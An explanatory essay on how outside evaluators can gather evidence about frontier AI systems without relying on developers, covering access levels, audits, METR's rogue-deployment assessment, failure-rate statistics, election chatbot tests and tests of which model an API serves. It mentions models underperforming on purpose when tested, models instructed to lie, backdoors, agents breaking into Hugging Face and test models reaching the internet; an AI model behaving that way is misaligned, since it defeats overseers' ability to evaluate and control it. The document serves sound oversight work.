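# Independent sources of evidence for outside evaluators of AI systems

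## Why would an evaluator want evidence the developer does not supply?

An outside evaluator is a person or body, other than the developer or its employees, that tests an AI system or checks the developer's claims about it. Most outside evaluation concerns frontier systems, the most capable current general-purpose models, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually run on their own servers and sell as a service. Those companies also test their own products, and much of what the public knows about the risks comes from their reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

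There are few outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, names METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims; and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute also assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

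A safety claim is a statement, true or false, that a developer makes about a system's behaviour, safeguards or risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, gives a typical example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A company's promise to take safety seriously is not a safety claim in this sense, because no finding could contradict it.

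Testing an AI system can't confirm everything its developer says about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring what a system or a company is like, and "verification" for establishing whether a particular statement is true. Suppose a developer states that its new model fell short of a danger threshold in biology, and that staff ran the test on the version now on sale. An evaluator can put biology questions to the model and form a view about whether it reaches the threshold. But questioning the model won't reveal which version the staff tested, how hard they tried to draw the ability out, or whether an earlier run came out worse. Those are facts about the company, and the evidence for them is in logs, memos and people's memories.

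In a LessWrong post, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Buck suspects that in the main period of risk, third parties should generate only a fairly small part of the relevant facts, and companies should report the rest. An outside evaluator would then analyse evidence that came mostly from the company being evaluated.

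### How far a developer can open the door

Developer-granted access is whatever an evaluator can use only because the developer allows it: models, data, documents, staff, and premises. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

An evaluator with black-box access sends queries to a model and reads its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Even then, the evaluator can test only a small sample of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, the hidden triggers that change a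 model's behaviour.

Grey-box access gives an evaluator some of the model's internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which score how likely the model is to produce each candidate for the next word or word fragment. With these scores, the evaluator can estimate the chance of a harmful answer directly, whereas a black-box tester would have to ask the same question many times and count the harmful answers. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples and may bring out an ability that safety training had only hidden. White-box access adds the rest, including the weights (the numbers set in training that define the model) and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). The evaluator can then alter the model's internal states to look for behaviour that no prompt has triggered.

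Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each pairing a type of model access with a type of information. Access Level 1 (AL1) pairs black-box queries with minimal information, such as the standing instructions the model receives and a list of its safeguards. AL2 pairs grey-box access with fuller information, such as a detailed description of the company's own test methods, and AL3 pairs white-box access with complete internal reports and transcripts. All three assume that evaluators get at least 20 business days, the figure in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outsider had done white-box testing of a closed frontier model.

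Some of the information at AL1 is just the developer's word. For instance, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful to know if it is true.

### The argument for going deeper

Brundage and colleagues think that most current assessment is too shallow to rely on, and they want audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that a company runs many models at once, including research versions and builds for particular customers, so an auditor can give the flagship product a fair and favourable report without examining a riskier system. A company with a well-guarded public service can also protect its stored weights poorly, and a thief who takes the weights can run them without the safeguards. They also expect public evidence to become less useful, because developers may keep their most dangerous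 systems in-house or publish less about risks for fear of helping criminals, and models may underperform on purpose when tested.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit can give:

- AAL-1 lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies on queries plus a little internal material. It can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. The authors' loose estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
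- AAL-2 lasts months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and adds some internal signals, decision records and interviews with staff. It can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results.
- AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement with white-box access and authority to examine any part of the company. It should catch most concealment.
- AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification. With tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections, it should catch deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company. Like AAL-3, it could cost several million dollars a year.

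The authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible.

Many of the people who proposed the AAL scheme work for bodies that carry out or promote such assessments, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. Even so, an evaluator with only a customer's account cannot examine a model that customers cannot use. The scheme's proposers acknowledge that an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's representations largely at face value, and that an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At the levels they thought reachable by the middle of 2026, the auditor sees more material but still gets most of it from the company. Their remedies for selective disclosure include protected channels for whistleblowers and systematic comparison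 of the company's public and private documents. A statement that is already public adds something that another document from the company does not, because the company can no longer adjust it to suit the audit.

### What stayed in the companies' hands

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows the terms on which developers granted an evaluator deep access. In this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought, and extensive non-public information on what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose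 in the public report that followed. METR concluded that the agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It probably could not have reached that finding from public products alone.

The companies had no veto over the public report. They received a courtesy draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

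A company could also leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

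METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced the offer of a silent exit and the relatively high bar it set for disputing a redaction. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these terms do not make them false, but the terms gave the companies a large say in which supporting facts the public saw.

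Other agreements give the developer more control over what testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from contracts under which testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish. One excerpt, however, lifts confidentiality from noncommercial research findings from publicly released versions. An evaluator who wants to publish without asking for approval therefore has a reason to test the public version as well.

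Access also restricts what an evaluator can say in conversation. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may comment on developers only where public information supports the comment. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, since a listener could work out the rest by elimination. A METR researcher might therefore know that a company's statement is wrong but be unable to say so until the fact becomes public. Even the embedded evaluators of late 2026, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are there by the company's agreement.

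### Why developers hold back

Developers have legitimate reasons for these limits. Their models are expensive to build and valuable to steal, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, worry about accidents and about state-sponsored intruders who might exploit an evaluator's access. Information can also leak unintentionally, since log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Privacy law restricts who may see some of the data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some technical information. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary".

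Evaluators make mistakes. Some time after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had misconfigured a test environment meant to be sealed off, and that models under test had reached the public internet.

Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, accept that it carries real dangers but think known safeguards can probably contain them. Some of the more ambitious tools are still immature. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that protect the developer's model and the evaluator's tests from each other, they had worked only on small systems outside commercial use. However quickly these tools mature, the security objection applies to material that leaves the developer's control, and an evaluator who reads a court file puts no model weights at risk.

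### Four questions to ask of a record

An independent channel is a source of evidence that the developer cannot close, edit or withhold at will. Few sources fit that description perfectly, so it is better to treat independence as a matter of degree. An evaluator can judge how independent a source is by asking who creates the record, who can alter it, who can cut it off, and who stands to lose if an entry is false. The last question matters because people who could lose money or a lawsuit over a false entry have a reason to take care.

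An evaluator can be financially independent of developers and still depend on them for evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens (units of model use) that developers provide. In the pilot, METR ran its own tests and drew on public sources, but it still needed the companies to supply their internal models and non-public facts about how staff used and monitored them.

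| Source | Who creates it | Who can alter it | Who can cut it off | Who pays for a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-granted access | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, if anyone finds out |
| Public interface (API) | The developer's system, in answer to the evaluator's queries | The developer can change the model, but not the evaluator's saved log | The developer | The evaluator, for a false log; the developer, if it is caught misleading testers |
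| Users' reports | Users | Users and the host site | The host site | Usually nobody |
| Incident databases | Editors, often working from the press | Editors | Editors and their funders | Editors, in reputation |
| Other companies' records | Customers, hosts, security firms | The company that holds them | That company, sometimes under contract with the developer | The holder, if it acts on them |
| Purchasing, court and company filings | Officials, litigants, the developer itself | The filer, usually by a visible amendment | A court or agency | The filer, who may face legal penalties |
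| Leaked documents | Usually the developer's staff | Anyone who passes them on | The source, until publication | The leaker or publisher, if exposed |

A source can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A developer writes its own company filings, but a false statement to investors can bring penalties that a false statement in a blog post may not. A leaked memo also comes from inside the company, though its author probably wrote it for colleagues. A user's complaint comes from someone the developer does not control, but it is very easy to invent.

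Outside evaluators must also decide how to score a developer that discloses little. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. Guessing generously instead rewards companies for hiding bad news. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This seems fair when the company has refused a request, but the same rule would be harsher on a company that nobody asked.

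The public interface does poorly on the second and third questions. A developer can change the model behind it without notice and can close the account of a tester it dislikes, although it cannot shut the service to everyone without losing its sales. Even so, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

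## What can be established by testing the version anyone can buy?

An outside evaluator with an ordinary customer's account can question a model as often as the budget and the terms of service allow, and can keep every answer. Evaluators usually do this through the public interface, or API, which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. A program can send thousands of questions overnight, so the evaluator can measure how often something goes wrong instead of collecting striking examples.

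A developer's claim that its chatbot gives voters reliable information can't be tested until someone decides which voters, which questions and how reliable. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) turned a similar question into something they could count in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. For each of ten American states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, on matters such as postal voting and identification, and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. They put every question in English and Spanish to the default free models of six developers and collected 2,400 answers.

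Before scoring, the team used official sources to compile a full answer to every ordinary question. An answer passed only if it was current, correct and complete. Answers that were basically right but left out a step, when missing that step could lose somebody their vote, went into a separate class, as did outdated answers and false ones. A language model made a first pass, seven analysts assigned the scores, and analysts then independently re-scored a sample of 300 to check consistency.

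Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 29 per cent were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Only 12 per cent were outdated or inaccurate, which the team thought could meaningfully mislead a voter. Either figure could be reported as the failure rate, which is a good reason to define failure before the results come in.

The evaluator must also say how uncertain the result is. GPT-5.5 came first, with 89 per cent of its 150 English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 per cent. With 150 questions, chance can move such a score by about five percentage points either way, so their order could be luck. The team asked each question only once, although a model may answer differently the next time, and calls the differences indicative rather than exact. The team also picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where models are more likely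 to make mistakes, so its 29 per cent figure is not an estimate for the whole country.

### Failures that almost never happen

A few hundred questions are enough to measure common errors. But many safety claims are about much rarer events. One such claim might be that a model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. An evaluator who tries 1,000 requests and sees no failure has not shown that the rate is that low.

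If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np must be about 3 and the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

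A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of "under 1 in 100,000" takes roughly 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the evaluator needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

Refuting a claim can take far fewer requests than confirming it. If a developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 requests will produce about three failures on average. If the developer's figure were right, fewer than one in 200,000 such tests would produce three or more failures. A small outside team can therefore show that a claim is badly wrong, though it will struggle to confirm an accurate one.

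Sending the requests may cost less than scoring the results. 300,000 trials cost $3,000 at one cent for a question and its answer, or $300,000 at a dollar for each long task by an AI agent. Scoring them by hand at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, so evaluators let another model do most of the scoring, and its mistakes affect the result. False alarms do limited damage because a person can check them, but missed failures are worse. If the model misses half of the failures, a run of trials with no detected failures has to be twice as long to support the same conclusion. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to score the leading questions, and judged it 92 to 100 per cent accurate after checking a 5 per cent sample by hand. That is accurate enough to measure common failures, but not nearly enough to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000.

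Academics have already collected answers on a larger scale than this. A team at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), and gathered more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Repeating the same questions is a sensible way to track change, but it does not produce 16 million independent trials, because a model that handles a question safely one day will probably handle it safely the next. The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the requests the claim is about.

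Outside evaluators have difficulty matching their test requests to real use, and a model's failure rate depends on the requests it receives. If a model answered 300,000 cooking questions well, evaluators would still learn nothing about how it responds to a user determined to get dangerous instructions. Testing it with 300,000 expert attacks would greatly overstate the failure rate in everyday use. The developer has logs of what people ask, but the evaluator has to guess. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials about the questions in their study, but still tested each question without any earlier conversation. Real users ask follow-ups, and in a long exchange they may shift a model's answers towards their own view.

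### When the outside score came out lower

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created and runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The gap does not prove that the first figure was false. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), allowed more computing per problem, or used a different set of problems, since the older edition had 180 and the newer one 290. The model may also have changed between December and its release. But Epoch's run did show that a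 customer who bought o3 in April could not count on the headline score in an ordinary test.

The FrontierMath benchmark was not fully independent of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see all but 50 that Epoch held back. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. An evaluator who re-runs a developer's benchmark does not correct its errors or remove any advantage the developer may have from seeing the questions.

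The case of Meta's Llama 4, also from April 2025, was simpler. Meta had promoted the model's place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It then admitted that the promoted scores came from a different version from the one it had given developers. Outsiders could have repeated the test perfectly on the public version without reproducing the result. (Whether an evaluator can tell which version is answering is a separate problem.)

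METR has also occasionally tested models without their developers' help. It lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement, all from the first half of 2025, cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the developer cannot cut off an evaluator's access.

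In the last and largest of the three, METR reached six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks and combined these with a set of shorter tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The best of the six, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a horizon of 31 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 64. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, had a horizon of 92 minutes, with a range of 46 to 169. METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the best models of late 2024.

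So an evaluator can place a model roughly on the frontier's timeline without help from its developer. The exact time horizon is less certain. In February, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put DeepSeek-V3's horizon at about 30 minutes and found the model very sensitive to the scaffold. In June, the estimate for the same model on a different set of tasks was 18 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day per model on drawing out its abilities, and acknowledged that another scaffold might do much better. Its set-up could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose. Failures under these conditions are therefore only weak evidence that a model can't do something, though a single success is enough to show that it can.

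### The developer interface and the chatbot

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a much larger voting test that the firm Dewey Digital ran for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. By late October 2026, the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is a reasonable way to approximate what people type, at least into a search engine.

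In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy varied more by service than by question. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

In NPR's November 2026 story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

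Anthropic's objection is fair in principle. A consumer chatbot is a model plus whatever the company adds to it, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that an API may lack the chatbot's standing instructions, content filters and election safeguards. These additions also change. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled by the organisation Democracy Works with state and local officials. A test through the API would miss this feature if OpenAI had added it only to ChatGPT.

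The same difficulty arose in 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. OpenAI had pledged that ChatGPT would direct voters to the official site CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers they collected did so, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The pledge covered ChatGPT and the test used the model underneath it, so the result does not establish that OpenAI broke its pledge. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the two do not always give the same answers, but pointed out that many other services run on the developer interfaces, so errors there still reach the public.

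If the 2026 web results were comparable, missing safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both scores, though testing through the web interface is slower. Meta offered no comparable API, so de la Fuente and colleagues had to type their questions into its chatbot by hand, and they warn against comparing its results directly with the others.

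Other 2026 tests of chatbots on voting found very different error rates. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* reports that verifiable errors fell from 8.2 per cent for ChatGPT and 6.9 per cent for Google's AI in late 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. States United also found that accurate answers were often incomplete, which de la Fuente and colleagues would have scored as a failure. These tests used different questions and definitions, and partly different services, so none of their figures can be taken as the overall error rate of chatbots on elections.

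### Where more queries can replace deeper access

An evaluator with only a customer's account can usually buy more queries but not a view of the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far more queries can make up for less access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had to learn from, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. Access ranged from the final output, through the model's raw scores, to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starts.

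In one task, Goyal and colleagues used a probe to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, with gaps of many sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries, a large probe could estimate the gap quite accurately from the final predictions alone. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a customer who sees enough outputs has the information needed to estimate it.

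They also tested whether an auditor could catch a developer that cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input. They built 1,500 small models that give yes-or-no answers, and chose each substitute answer to be the opposite of the true one, with equal confidence. They measured how likely the probe was to give a manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access to only the yes or no, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the final answer, and they added little after about 100 per model.

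This is a problem for anyone who relies on outputs alone, because an auditor could not have overcome it by making more queries. It may not fully apply to chatbots, since a paragraph of text gives an auditor much more to check than a single yes or no.

For the remaining task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe read a question and the model's reply and had to judge whether the model, which sometimes had secret instructions to deceive, was lying. They used the same scale from 0.5 to 1:

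| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With thirty times as many transcripts, the probe made up most of the difference but still scored slightly below one that could see a single hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where extra data could make up for the missing layers.

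These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Deeper access does not guarantee that they will work on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. On those, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more training data usually lowered this score slightly, perhaps because they learned the quirks of one kind of lie.

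Goyal and colleagues present their results as lower bounds, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used toy models, and the third used benchmark transcripts rather than a real audit. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. Queries seem to substitute well for access when the claim is about average outputs, but poorly when someone may be tampering with the answers or when the aim is to explain why a model behaves as it does.

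### What a customer never sees

Outside evaluators who rely on public access cannot test a model that the company does not sell. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three METR researchers conducted the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that even these researchers could not query the main model involved.

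Testing the public version also can't show how a company uses its models internally. A customer can find out whether a model will write harmful code on request, but not what permissions the company gives its own agents or what those agents have done with them. METR says the public needs more evidence on what a developer's internal incidents show, whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

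A developer's monitoring is hard to test from a customer's account. An evaluator can see that a filter has blocked a request, but not whether anyone reviewed it. Sending suspicious requests and waiting for a ban would show little, and may break the terms of service. A ban would show only that the company had caught that one account, and if no ban came, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the monitoring had missed the requests or staff had seen them and decided to keep watching.

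## How can an evaluator tell which model is answering?

A test result applies to the model that gave the answers, and a customer usually has to rely on the provider to say which model that was. The provider may be the developer or, for an open-weight model, any company that hosts a copy. It can update the weights, rewrite the standing instructions or add a filter without changing the model's listed name. It can also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation).

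A model's answers can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025, and that nobody detected them for weeks although they affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. An evaluator who tested the model in those weeks may have measured the effects of the bugs as well as the model.

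A company can also change a model's behaviour for only some requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it said in the system card (the developer's report on a new model) that a classifier would look for people using Fable to develop frontier language models, and that the company would silently degrade their answers. After public criticism, Anthropic instead visibly sent those requests to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*. An evaluator measuring how well Fable does AI research would have asked questions that could set off the classifier, and so might have underestimated the model.

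### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model normally picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a list of likely ones, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that they came from different models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats identification as a statistical two-sample problem. The evaluator collects one set of answers from a reference known to be genuine and another from the provider, then tests whether both could have come from the same probability distribution.

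They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent answers from the reference, and y and y′ are two from the provider, all to the same prompt. The kernel k scores how alike two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other source's. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

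Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the kernel k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. (*AgentProv* (2026) uses such a kernel to compare the tools that AI agents choose.) The reference model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and the provider's model 50 per cent. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two provider answers with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A reference answer matches a provider answer with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. So MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

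The evaluator has only samples, and so must find out how large a difference chance alone could produce. One way is to pool the answers, shuffle them, split them into two groups and recompute the statistic, thousands of times. If each source gives ten answers, with eight "yes" answers from one and five from the other, about 35 per cent of shuffles will produce a gap at least that large, so the gap is weak evidence that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each and the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 will.

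Longer answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. In simulations they asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected about ten answers to each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked models. (Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a machine's.)

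"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model, and together they covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original model's as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

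A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. It also doesn't show that the answers are worse, since the distance between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy on a programming task. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the work before its public release.

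### Open-weight models: checking against a copy

An evaluator who can download a model can run a genuine copy as often as needed and pay the provider only for the answers under test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 prompts once to the provider and 100 times to their own copy. They scored each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words tended to fall, then ranked the provider's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the positions should spread evenly over the 100 prompts. Positions that bunch together indicate that the provider's setup differs from the copy in some way.

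Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39 to 64 per cent for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, depending on the model. For 8-bit versions it was 5 to 13 per cent, hardly better than the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Hidden instructions designed to break a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, at 86 to 90 per cent. This is encouraging for safety evaluators, who will usually care more about hidden instructions than about mild compression.

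Trivial differences can also make a test report a mismatch. When Zhu and colleagues ran the MMD test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it reported a mismatch every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and the rate fell to 21 per cent once the researchers restored it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host. In their trials, the MMD test's power to detect compression in smaller models never reached 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent.

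Honest hosts of the same model differ because they choose their own settings, such as the temperature (how random the model's choices are), penalties for repetition and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. The test uses a genuine copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is, then adjusts a single temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces some answers that stay surprising after the adjustment. The test counts these answers and raises an alarm if there are more than the genuine copy produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

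TokenRhythm's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that its researchers took to be honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check. The researchers then simulated providers that sent 10 per cent of requests to a substitute model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never did, even with 400 requests. When the researchers recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same range of settings that honest providers might use, neither detected a 10 per cent substitution in the short-answer trials. Much of the power reported for these older tests therefore depends on knowing the provider's settings.

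*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries, m, that an evaluator needs when a provider diverts only some requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the fraction of requests diverted, q is the chance that a diverted answer is detectable, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the evaluator accepts. If the provider diverts 10 per cent of requests, half of the diverted answers are detectable and the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the substitution, then m, the number of requests needed, is about 60. If the provider diverts only 1 per cent, m is about 600. This is the rule of three again, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3. The true number is higher when the genuine model sometimes produces suspicious answers too.

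### Closed models: watching for change

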